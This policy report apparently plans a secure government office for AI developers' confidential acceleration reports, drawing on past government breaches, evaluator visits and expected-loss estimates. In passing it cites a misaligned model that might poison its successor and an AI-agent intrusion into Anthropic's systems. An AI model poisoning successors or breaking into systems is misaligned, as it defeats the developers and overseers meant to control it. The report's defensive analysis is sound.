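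The closest parallel is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA. From 2007 an anti-terrorism programme required plants with dangerous chemicals to report what they held, analyse their own weak points and describe their security measures. They also submitted the names of employees and visitors for checks against the terrorist watch list. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but CISA still had the files when an intruder broke into the system on January 23, 2024.

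CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that the intruder came through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which lets staff log in to a network remotely, and installed a webshell, a hidden page that accepts commands over the internet. CISA noticed on January 26 and took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied data or got past the Ivanti device. CISA had encrypted all the files, and the intruder didn't have access to the keys.

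Following official advice promptly would not have kept the intruder out. Ivanti had announced the flaws on January 10, and CISA had ordered civilian agencies to apply Ivanti's temporary fix by January 22. Attackers could get around both that fix and Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering, according to SC Media's *Over 100K possibly impacted by Ivanti-related CISA compromise*. A full patch came out only at the end of the month.

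The encryption is the better reason to think the plans are safe, because finding no evidence of theft doesn't prove that nothing was stolen, especially when the intruder controlled the device that would have recorded it. TechRadar's *CISA warns chemical facilities may have been hacked in CSAT breach* reported that CISA still treated the case as a major incident under federal law because of the number of people and plants at risk.

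Journalists revealed the intrusion in March, but CISA did not confirm until June that hackers might have reached the plants' data, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. If a plant's plan described a broken fence, earlier notice might have let the plant repair it up to five months sooner. Such a delay would matter more to an AI developer whose report described an unfixed weakness in its monitoring. CISA also had no addresses for the people whose names it had checked, so it had to ask the companies to notify them voluntarily.

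The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had files stolen from its EDGAR system. Companies use EDGAR to file their results, and can send a test filing first to check that the system accepts the format. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes how hackers allegedly copied thousands of test filings to a server in Lithuania between May and October 2016. Their methods included phishing, malware and directory traversal, in which an attacker alters the address of a requested file so that the server returns a file from a private folder.

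On May 19, 2016, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m., and the hackers stole it six minutes later. By 3:59, a trader working with them had bought $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced record expected earnings at 4:02, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. The SEC (2019) charged nine defendants over the scheme and alleged that traders had used stolen results before at least 157 earnings releases, making at least $4.1 million.

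Test filings were supposed to contain dummy data. A person familiar with the system told Fortune (2017) that "a couple" of companies had sent real figures. The number must have been much higher, since companies report quarterly and 157 releases in six months would involve at least 50 companies. An office that receives acceleration reports should expect developers to make the same mistake, for example by uploading last quarter's real report to see whether the portal works.

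The SEC's technical staff found the software defect in 2016, fixed it and reported the incident to US-CERT. Jay Clayton, who became chairman in May 2017, learned of the incident only that August, through an enforcement investigation. In his *Testimony on “Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission”*, Clayton (2017) told senators that the repair seemed to have worked. The staff had apparently fixed the program without recognising how valuable the files behind it were. Clayton (2018) later acknowledged that technical and organisational failings had delayed the agency's understanding of the intrusion.

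Outside auditors did little to help. GAO found that the SEC had resolved 47 of 58 earlier security recommendations by September 2016 and praised its progress on financial systems, but the hackers were copying test filings that month.

Afterwards the SEC appointed a chief risk officer, tested its systems more often and stopped collecting Social Security numbers on several forms. The SEC (2019) also let investment funds file their monthly holdings data within 60 days of the end of each quarter, instead of within 30 days of the end of each month. In 2024 the agency decided that its security had improved and that it needed fresher data, so it again chose more frequent filing. The larger fund groups now have until November 2027 to comply, according to Lofchie's *SEC Delays Compliance Dates for Fund Reporting Rule*.

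The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told Congress in April 2025 about a similar breach, in which somebody had used an administrator's account to read its officials' email. The messages included details of banks' financial condition. According to press reports, the intruder had access to about 150,000 messages over more than a year, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by sending the OCC less information electronically. Banks can't refuse their examiners' requests for information, so the two banks used slower channels instead.

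### Court files and the failure to fix a known weakness

Federal courts keep their documents in an electronic filing system. Most are public, but judges seal some, for example to protect an informant. Hackers broke into this system in 2020. Jerrold Nadler, who then chaired the House Judiciary Committee, blamed three hostile foreign actors and called the breach "startling in breadth and scope", according to The Record.

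Hackers later breached the US courts' systems again. They used stolen logins and a flaw in an outdated server, kept their access for several years and searched specifically for sealed records, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025), which drew on two anonymous sources and part of an internal report. The sources said investigators had found evidence that a Russian state group was involved.

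*Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the hackers had targeted weaknesses like those used in 2020. If so, the judiciary had about four years to close them. It began introducing multifactor login only in May 2025, ten years after OPM did so for its remote users. The courts had hired a security company in autumn 2024, and it finished the clean-up by the end of that year, months before the stronger login arrived.

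The official account gives much less detail. In *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), U.S. Courts acknowledged "sophisticated and persistent" attacks but did not say when they happened, how the attackers got in or how many files they stole. Court Watch reported a senator's complaint that Congress couldn't get the details either. The years of access and the Russian connection therefore rest on Bloomberg's sources. The judiciary's response suggests that the loss was serious. Within three days in September 2025, more than 20 courts stopped anyone from viewing sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Other courts went back to paper for some sealed filings.

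The judiciary also sped up the schedule for its new filing system by two to three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). The upgrade could cost $800 million, and the courts will raise the fees for reading public records to help pay for it, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*. A new office with one small repository would pay a tiny fraction of that to replace an old server. But it would need to budget for a replacement every few years, and the courts' experience suggests that this spending is easy to put off.

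In October 2026, *Arizona court hack leads to theft of over 1 million American's data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that hackers had stolen personal data on 1.3 million people from Arizona's courts after somebody clicked a link in an email.

### Attacks through a supplier

In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign its customers' logins, which let them forge logins that Microsoft's servers would accept. The two departments could not have stopped this with stronger passwords or smart cards. According to Fortune (2024), the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

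The State Department noticed the breach because it had paid Microsoft for a more detailed log of who opened which messages, and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Many customers didn't have that log. Microsoft later included it in cheaper subscriptions.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. It concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board also found that Microsoft had claimed to know the probable cause when it didn't. How the hackers got the key remained unexplained.

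An office in the Commerce Department would probably use the same kind of hosted email. Even if it kept every acceleration report in a well-defended repository, an analyst might email a colleague a two-paragraph summary of one, and a thief with access to the mailbox would find it by searching for the developer's name.

An attack on a supplier can also disrupt government work without anyone stealing data. BAE Systems runs the centre that sends out notices for all federal bankruptcy courts, and an attack in October 2026 stopped it, according to U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026). Two weeks later BAE said that no one had extracted any data and that the system was back, as Greig (2026) reported in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*. In the meantime, judges had needed emergency powers to extend deadlines.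 If a portal for acceleration reports failed in the week they were due, the office could accept hand-delivered reports, but it would have to say in advance whether late reports broke the law.

### People who already had access

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance with SCI approval because he maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he used the chat service Discord to leak hundreds of classified documents from a Top Secret network. He first typed out passages and later posted photographs of papers he had taken home. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

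Teixeira was an insider who didn't need to break in, and nobody monitored what staff printed. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and that supervisors had twice told him to stop, but they didn't report all they knew to security officials. The inspector general concluded that the leaks could have ended several months earlier if any of three people had done so.

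A technician needs to keep the network running but rarely needs to read what is on it. Teixeira's account let him do both. The problem would be worse in a small office with one technician, because that person would also know all 20 analysts and could easily explain being at any of their desks.

Senior officials pose a different risk because they can get exceptions to security rules. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only. Most staff in CISA's parent department couldn't open ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception and got one. The uploads set off automated alarms, and officials reviewed whether any harm had resulted. CISA said his use of ChatGPT was brief and authorised.

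The consequences could be more serious with acceleration reports. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so an official who pasted in a Google report for a summary would be sending Google's figures to a competitor. Anyone who can grant exceptions to the chatbot rule should therefore have to refuse them for repository files, even when the agency head asks.

John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, told Parliament in July 2025 that an official had emailed a spreadsheet outside government systems in February 2022, believing that it listed about 150 people. It also contained hidden details of some 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. No system flagged the mistake, and the Ministry of Defence discovered it 18 months later, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. A cleared reviewer who converts outgoing files to plain text would probably have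 caught the mistake.

### Which safeguard would have worked

The last column of the table gives the measure that would most plausibly have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it. These entries are judgements about what might have happened, and a skilled intruder blocked at one point may find another way in.

| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | Material at risk | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
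| CISA chemical tool, 2024 | Flaw in a remote-access device | Three days | Plants' security plans; no theft found | Encryption with separate keys, which seems to have held |
| SEC, 2016 | Defect in custom software | Months | Unpublished earnings | Keeping real figures out of test filings |
| Federal courts, to 2024 or later | Stolen logins, outdated server | Apparently years | Sealed court files | Multifactor login and a new server after 2020 |
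| Arizona courts, 2026 | Link in an email | Unclear | Data on 1.3 million people | Limiting what one employee's account can reach |
| State and Commerce email, 2023 | Forged logins | About a month | 60,000 State Department messages, and others | Keeping sensitive matter out of email |
| OCC email, 2023–2025 | Administrator's account | Over a year | Banks' financial details | Alerts on administrators who open others' mail |
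| Bankruptcy notices, 2026 | Attack on a contractor | Unclear | Service stopped; no theft, according to BAE | A second way to send notices |
| Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Authorised access | Over a year | Hundreds of classified documents | Limiting technicians' reading and reporting early warnings |
| CISA chatbot, 2025 | Authorised exception | Weeks at most | Internal contracting documents | No exceptions for senior staff |
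| UK spreadsheet, 2022 | Emailed by mistake | 18 months | Details of 18,700 applicants | A second person checking outgoing files |

Two-factor login would have blocked the stolen password in the OPM case, but among the breaches described here it would clearly have helped only the courts, and perhaps the OCC. It does not stop a forged login, an attack through a flaw in the server's own software, or an employee who logs in properly. If the office has money for only one more safeguard after two-factor login, these cases suggest it should be keeping less sensitive information. CISA had no obvious need for 16 years of security plans once the programme had lapsed, and the SEC had no use for a real earnings figure in a test file.

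Time before discovery varies more than anything else in the table. CISA, whose own specialists ran the investigation, noticed an intruder in three days, while the courts apparently took years. A repository office with 20 analysts would be closer to the courts in detection time unless someone else monitored its network.

### Why the cases can't give a breach rate

The way these breaches were discovered is a reason not to assume that most breaches are. The State Department caught the email theft with a log that many other customers lacked. Traders' profits exposed their link to the stolen EDGAR filings. Teixeira posted secrets where teenagers could read them. A foreign intelligence service that wanted acceleration reports would have no reason to sell, trade on or publish what it took, so the known cases probably underrepresent the thieves who should worry the office most.

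A list of breaches also leaves out the repositories that nobody has broken into. Federal agencies hold confidential drug applications, merger filings and unpublished patent applications, and most of these repositories rarely make the news. Without counting them, nobody can calculate the probability of a breach from such a list. Suppose the public knows of six breaches in ten years and agencies detect half of those that happen, so the real number is 12. With 50 comparable repositories, each would have a 2.4% chance of a breach per year, or about 11% over five years. With 1,000, the chance would be 0.12% per year, or 0.6% over five. The counts of 50 and 1,000 are both guesses, and the resulting estimates differ almost twentyfold.

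Governments also publish less about classified losses. Only one case in the table involves a Top Secret network, and it became public because the documents were already online. The table therefore can't show that classified networks suffer fewer thefts than unclassified ones. The evidence that a separate network is harder to attack from abroad has to come from how such networks work, with some support from the fact that Teixeira was an insider.

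Secrecy can hide unclassified losses as well. From September 2023 until July 2025, a British court order forbade anyone to mention the Afghan spreadsheet or the order itself. Someone compiling this table in 2024 would have left out that row without knowing it. American accounts may also become scarcer, because in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which provided much of what is known about the email theft.

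The cases are still good evidence that, even in agencies with skilled staff, real data ends up in test files, officials ask for exceptions, and old servers stay in use after a warning. An office can guard against each of these failures without knowing how common they are, but it can't tell Congress or a developer how likely its repository is to get through the next five years without a breach.

### The companies' own copies

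Developers keep the originals of their reports, and their systems can be breached too. In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral's researchers said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outsiders invited to look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

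Even if Anthropic's account is correct, the case is relevant to acceleration reports. Companies protect model weights most strongly, but a quarterly report is an office document that people draft, comment on and send to lawyers, so copies may well sit in the same kinds of systems as salary records and messages.

This supports leaving the companies' own text unclassified, since a thief could steal a draft from the company instead. But one case, which the intruders announced, is not enough to show whether companies or agencies are more secure. To compare them, the office would need to know how each developer stores its drafts, and it could ask for that in the report.

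If AI agents can get from outside a company to its internal messages in under 12 hours, a government official who reads the repository's access logs once a week would usually learn of a theft several days after it was over.

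## Limiting what a breach can expose

An office can limit how much a thief could steal, even if it may not catch the thief in time. It can ask developers for less information, and split up or delete what they send. It can also leave documents with the developer and send people to read them there. Each of these choices makes the analysts' work harder, sometimes by more than the office might expect.

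### Asking for less

Suppose the office plans to question any developer whose internal models' share of computing rises by more than five points in a quarter. It needs the share, not the number of chips or the hours they ran. Charnock and colleagues recommend such normalised figures to avoid revealing how a company divides its computing. They also pick out four questions that offer a lot of information at little risk to the company:

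- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards cover the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?

Even this short file would touch on safeguards, so the office should ask what kinds exist and leave out how they work.

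The paper also describes a proposal to make a report's length depend on how much has changed since the last one. If little had changed in a quarter, the developer would mostly confirm its earlier report. This would keep many pages out of the repository, but the developer would decide whether enough had changed to require a fuller report.

Ratios alone can mislead an analyst. If a developer's total inference falls from 100 units to 70 while its internal models keep using about 22, the internal share rises from 22% to 31% even though internal use hasn't grown. The office can avoid this by also asking for total inference as an index, with the first quarter set at 100. The index shows how the total changes without revealing how much computing the company has.

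Ranges can hide how close a developer is to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, the non-profit evaluator, calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who read only the public description couldn't have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. If a factor of two would trigger a decision, the office should use a band such as 1.75 to 2.25, which shows that a developer is close, instead of one that ends at two.

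The biggest drawback of a summary is that nobody can redo the analysis from it. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. An analyst who received only the 1.9 figure could not have discovered this variation.

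### Separating and deleting what arrives

The office can replace developers' names with codes and keep the list of codes elsewhere. This is easy but gives weak protection, because a reader who sees scores jump in the month of a famous release can identify the company. Also removing the names of models, data centres and engineers helps a little more, but analysts then can't easily check claims against public information.

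Keeping each company's reports separate works better. If 20 analysts were split evenly among four developers, five people could read each company's files, and a thief with one analyst's password would get only one company's reports. But an analyst who reads only one company's reports has little idea what is normal. Moving analysts between teams every year would help them learn this, although after four years a few would have read every company's reports.

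Each report can also have its own encryption key, stored on a separate device that a different administrator runs. Separate keys seem to have protected the chemical plants' files at CISA. But the file server can't search encrypted reports, so an analyst who wants every mention of "synthetic data" has to open them one by one or ask for a search on a machine that temporarily holds the keys. A report can't be read if its key is lost, so the office needs to keep a spare in a safe.

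Deleting reports quickly limits what a thief can take at any one time. If the office deleted each report after a year, it would never hold many more than 16 from four developers, compared with 64 after four years if it kept them all. It could keep a table of ratios to track long-term trends after deleting the reports, but it couldn't go back to them to answer new questions.

Under the Federal Records Act, agencies can delete records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and a lawsuit or pending public-records request can stop deletion. The office should apply for a schedule before the first report arrives. Deleting a file leaves copies in backups, which are hard to find and erase one at a time. If every copy of a report is encrypted with a key used only for that report, the office can make them all unreadable by destroying the key and its spare. Someone outside the team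 should then try to restore the report from a backup and check that no analyst saved or emailed a readable copy.

Checking access logs can stop a theft partway, though it doesn't reduce what the office holds. If 20 analysts each open 30 files a day, the log grows by 600 entries, more than anyone will read carefully. Software could flag an analyst who opens another team's reports or an unusual number of files. If it flagged 2% of entries, someone would have 12 to check each day, which might take an hour. Analysts would have to explain unusual reading, and some would stop following up hunches. The technician who runs the system shouldn't do the checking, since they could also erase entries.

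### Reading the documents at the developer

The strongest protection is to leave the documents with the developer. The office then holds only the readers' conclusions and perhaps some notes, so a breach exposes little that the developer would want kept secret.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the closest real example for acceleration reports. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three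 times as fast.

Six METR employees now work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October. Using the company's equipment matters because evaluators are targets too, and one who takes documents home creates another copy to steal. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

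The main burden of this arrangement is staff time. METR's visit took about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at four developers every quarter would take about 440 a year, or ten people working 44 weeks each. That is half of the 20 analysts in the earlier example, not counting travel. The office could instead make one long visit to each developer a year and shorter ones in the other quarters to read only what had changed.

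Readers also need the right to report what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore learned METR's conclusion and that most of the best evidence was missing, but couldn't check the reasoning. Government readers should be able to take more than that back to their office, at least to a secure room, or the office will be in the same position as the public.

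Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reader who has both versions can judge whether the redacted passages would change the conclusion, and a government office could also ask for both.

Such readers don't always agree with the company. METR drew on the private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

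### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In September Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models.

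Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the government and can act against the bank, whereas METR is a private organisation that can do little more than publish its findings. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September doesn't change this. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator but creates no legal requirement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

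The case for embedding evaluators inside AI companies is strongest for events that happen long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers from internal use, such as a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the speed of research, because it shows little about how much of the work AI did. Apollo Research is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies followed its advice.

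Few rules for such a system exist yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. A law could go further by having developers pay into a common fund and a public body choose the evaluators. For acceleration reports, the law would also need to let evaluators send findings to the receiving office without the developer's approval.

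### When records change, disappear or can't be compared

If documents stay with the developer, it could edit a file before the next visit, lose it or end the visits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry. A legal right of access would address the revocation problem but not the staffing or the social ties.

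Officials could take away hashes, or cryptographic fingerprints, of the files they see on a visit, which can reveal whether a file was edited later. The developer could also send the office a hash of each supporting file on the day a report is due, which would cover files that officials have not yet seen. A structure called a Merkle tree can combine the hashes of a million log files into a single hash. The developer can later prove that any one file was among them by supplying about 20 other hashes.

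A hash can expose a secret that is easy to guess. If the rest of a document is predictable and the secret is a percentage to one decimal place, there are only 1,001 possibilities, and a thief with the hash can test them all almost instantly. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to each file before hashing it and keep that number with the file.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed it. The file may have been false from the start, or the developer may have left important files off the list. The office can check for both during a visit by choosing files itself and interviewing the engineers who made them.

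Developers may also delete logs to save storage, or a company may fail and sell its equipment. A sealed copy guards against losing the file. The developer encrypts the file and gives it to the government, then splits the key into three parts so that any two can rebuild it. The developer, a court and a federally funded research centre could hold one part each. If the developer refused to cooperate, the other two could open the file under a court order. Officials can't tell whether a sealed copy contains the right documents until it is opened, so they should open one at random each year with the developer present.

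Comparing companies is harder. Adding other developers' models cut METR's estimate for Anthropic from 1.9 to 1.4, so looking at one company alone can be misleading. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that other companies may tune theirs more closely to the benchmarks.

One team can visit several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, and except where it noted otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That pilot assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside the companies, not the speed of research. To measure acceleration, the visitors could run the same program on each developer's data and take away only the ratios. This would work only if the developers kept comparable records, which the office might have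 to require.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Evaluators therefore can't simply confirm a claim, and everyone else has to trust a judgement they can't examine. An office that relied on visits would have the same problem with its own files. It could reduce the problem by sending two teams to the same developer once a year and having each write its conclusions before talking to the other, though this would double the cost of the visit.

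### What a second copy adds to the expected loss

A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much these choices could matter. Let the harm from the theft of one full report be 1. Suppose the developer's copy has a 10% chance of being stolen each year, a separate government copy has a 5% chance, and the two thefts are independent.

Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a report from its developer and an independent 5% chance of stealing whatever the government holds, and that theft of the full report causes a loss of 1. If the government holds nothing, the expected loss is 0.100. If it holds the full report, the chance that the thief gets at least one copy is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, so the expected loss is 0.145. If it holds only a summary whose theft would do a tenth as much harm, the summary adds to the loss only when the developer's copy is safe. That adds 0.90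 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.0045, for a total of 0.1045. Holding the full report therefore raises the expected loss by 45%, compared with 4.5% for the summary.

On these numbers, holding the full report instead of the summary adds expected harm each year equal to about 4% (0.0405) of the harm from a theft. The office should hold full reports only if the extra detail prevents more harm than that each year. It might easily do so if the office would use the detail to decide whether to ask a developer to pause, but not if the office files the reports unread.

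Assuming the two thefts are independent makes little difference. If the government's copy were stolen only when the developer's was, the chance of losing a full copy would stay at 10%, and if the two were never both stolen, it would be 15%. The developer's security matters much more. If its copy had only a 1% chance of theft, a full government copy would raise the expected loss almost sixfold, from 0.010 to 0.0595. The case for summaries and visits is therefore strongest for the developers that protect their files best.

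### Why pooled reports attract thieves

Assuming a fixed 5% chance of a breach understates the risk to a repository that holds several companies' reports, because each added report makes it a more valuable target. Suppose a foreign intelligence service would have to spend $2 million to break in and values each developer's report at $1 million. It would not attack a repository with one report, but a repository with four would be worth $4 million to it, plus whatever it could learn by comparing them.

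If that interest raised the yearly chance of theft from the government to 15%, each developer's expected loss would change as follows. The estimate for the sealed copy assumes a 1 in 20 chance that a thief who takes the encrypted file also gets enough of the key to decrypt it.

| What the government holds | 5% chance of theft | 15% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only hashes | 0.100 | 0.100 |
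| Sealed copy | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Summary worth a tenth of the report | 0.1045 | 0.1135 |
| Full report | 0.145 | 0.235 |

If the government held full reports from four developers, their combined expected loss at the higher risk would be 0.94, compared with 0.40 if it held nothing. Keeping the reports in four separate stores would force a thief to break in four times, but only if the stores had different keys and administrators, and in a small office the same technician would probably run them all.

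The row for summaries understates the risk when the office pools them. A summary leaves out most of what a thief wants to know about one company, but it keeps the ratios needed to rank several. Four summaries in one folder could therefore be worth much more to a thief than four tenths of a report. The office would still need to store them separately and combine them only on the Secret network.

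## Planning a receiving office and testing whether it is ready

An agency that wants to open a report repository has to start several slow jobs: vetting people, getting a computer system authorized, and borrowing or building a secure room. Suppose it receives its funding on January 4, 2027, and chooses its recruits by March 1, which would be quick for the federal government and would probably require direct hiring. The office in this example has 20 posts: 16 technical analysts, a director, a security officer, a system administrator, and an intake officer who registers reports and checks the access logs.

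The office could hold only CUI, hold Secret material and read it in a borrowed room, or build its own SCIF and staff it with people cleared for Top Secret.

### What 20 people cost

Pay makes up most of the budget in all three versions. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which covers Washington, grade 13 starts at $121,785 and grade 14 at $143,913, and no salary exceeds $197,200. The Institute for Progress's cost model for a larger CAISI (now CAISSI) multiplies salary by 1.8 to get the full cost of a post. It then adds 10% for other overhead, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing.

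If the 16 analysts start at the bottom of grade 14 and the other four at the bottom of grade 13, the office costs about $6.5 million a year by this method. If all 20 earn the maximum, it costs about $9.2 million. Either amount would use most of the testing unit's $10 million appropriation. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it wants to spend the increase on testing models and tracking foreign AI, so a receiving office would have to compete with that work for the money.

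The institute also assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones. This office has one for every four, because a small team still needs separate people to run the system and to check its logs.

Background investigations are cheap by comparison. DCSA (2025) set the price of a Secret investigation at $455 from October 2026, the same as an investigation for a moderate-risk job that needs no clearance. A Top Secret investigation costs $5,890. The early checks that let someone start work are free, and continuous vetting costs $83.40 a year.

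Clearing AI researchers may cost more than this. DCSA charges another $990 if investigators have to check something abroad, and $1,056 if a Secret application raises a question that needs an interview. A researcher who needs both costs $2,501 to clear. Even if all 20 did, the total would be about $50,000, a fifth of what one analyst costs in a year, which is too little to justify limiting the number of Secret posts. The better reason to limit them is that each one shuts out nearly all foreign experts.

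DCSA generally can't begin work for a customer without a funded agreement, so the agency should check in the first week of January that its agreement covers the new posts.

### Three versions of the office

The cost ranges below cover the first year and assume that the agency pays all 20 people for the whole year. They include $0.5 million to $1.5 million for setting up the unclassified system, which must cover cloud services, security documents, independent assessors and a penetration test (an attack by hired testers). That range and the sums for terminals and equipment are assumptions.

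| | CUI only | Secret, borrowed room | Own SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with no clearance | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Secret posts | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Top Secret posts with SCI approval | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Jobs that can overlap | Vetting, system authorization, deletion schedule | The same, plus the room agreement and developers' facility clearances | The same, plus design and construction |
| Jobs that must follow one another | Security tests, repairs, signature | The same | Design approval, construction, accreditation, network connection |
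| Step that sets the opening date | Authorization to operate | Authorization to operate | Network connection inside the finished SCIF |
| Opening date | July 2027 to January 2028 | July 2027 to January 2028 | October 2027 to April 2028, or later |
| First-year cost | $7.0–10.7 million | $7.1–11.0 million | $8.6–14.3 million |

If the office will handle only controlled unclassified information (CUI), the agency rates its system, picks an approved cloud service and applies to the National Archives for permission to delete old reports, all in January. Recruits who file their forms on March 1 could start around March 12. But authorizing the system usually takes six months to a year, so they might have no reports to read until July or even the following January, and faster hiring wouldn't help. The agency would do better to bring in four analysts in March, to write the questions for developers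 and try out the portal, and the other 12 in May. That would save between $0.5 million and $0.7 million in pay.

This office can question each developer about its own figures, but it can't rank developers if it follows the rule that staff compare them only on a Secret network. It also can't read a model's score on the NSA's hacking test.

To handle Secret material in a borrowed room, eight analysts, the director, the security officer and the administrator need Secret clearances. If they file on March 1, the average clearance arrives around May 25, well before the system is ready. The agency can negotiate for the room over the same months, and if it uses the host's terminals, it has no second system to authorize. Adding Secret material therefore need not delay the opening. The extra cost is also small, at an assumed $0.1 million to $0.3 million for safes, terminals and payments to the host.

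One of the 11 will probably be among the slowest tenth of cases. The office could open without one analyst more easily than without its director, so the agency should choose a director who already has a clearance. It should also sponsor the developers' facility clearances in January, because even if everything went smoothly, they would probably arrive around early August. Until then, the office couldn't discuss its Secret findings with those companies.

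If the office has its own SCIF, fourteen people who read intelligence every day would need more space than a small reading room, perhaps 2,000 square feet. At builders' usual rates, that would cost $0.7 million to $2 million. Alarms, furniture and network links might add $0.5 million to $1 million, and a server for running AI models $0.3 million to $0.5 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for an enlarged CAISI, also calls for dedicated high-security computing.

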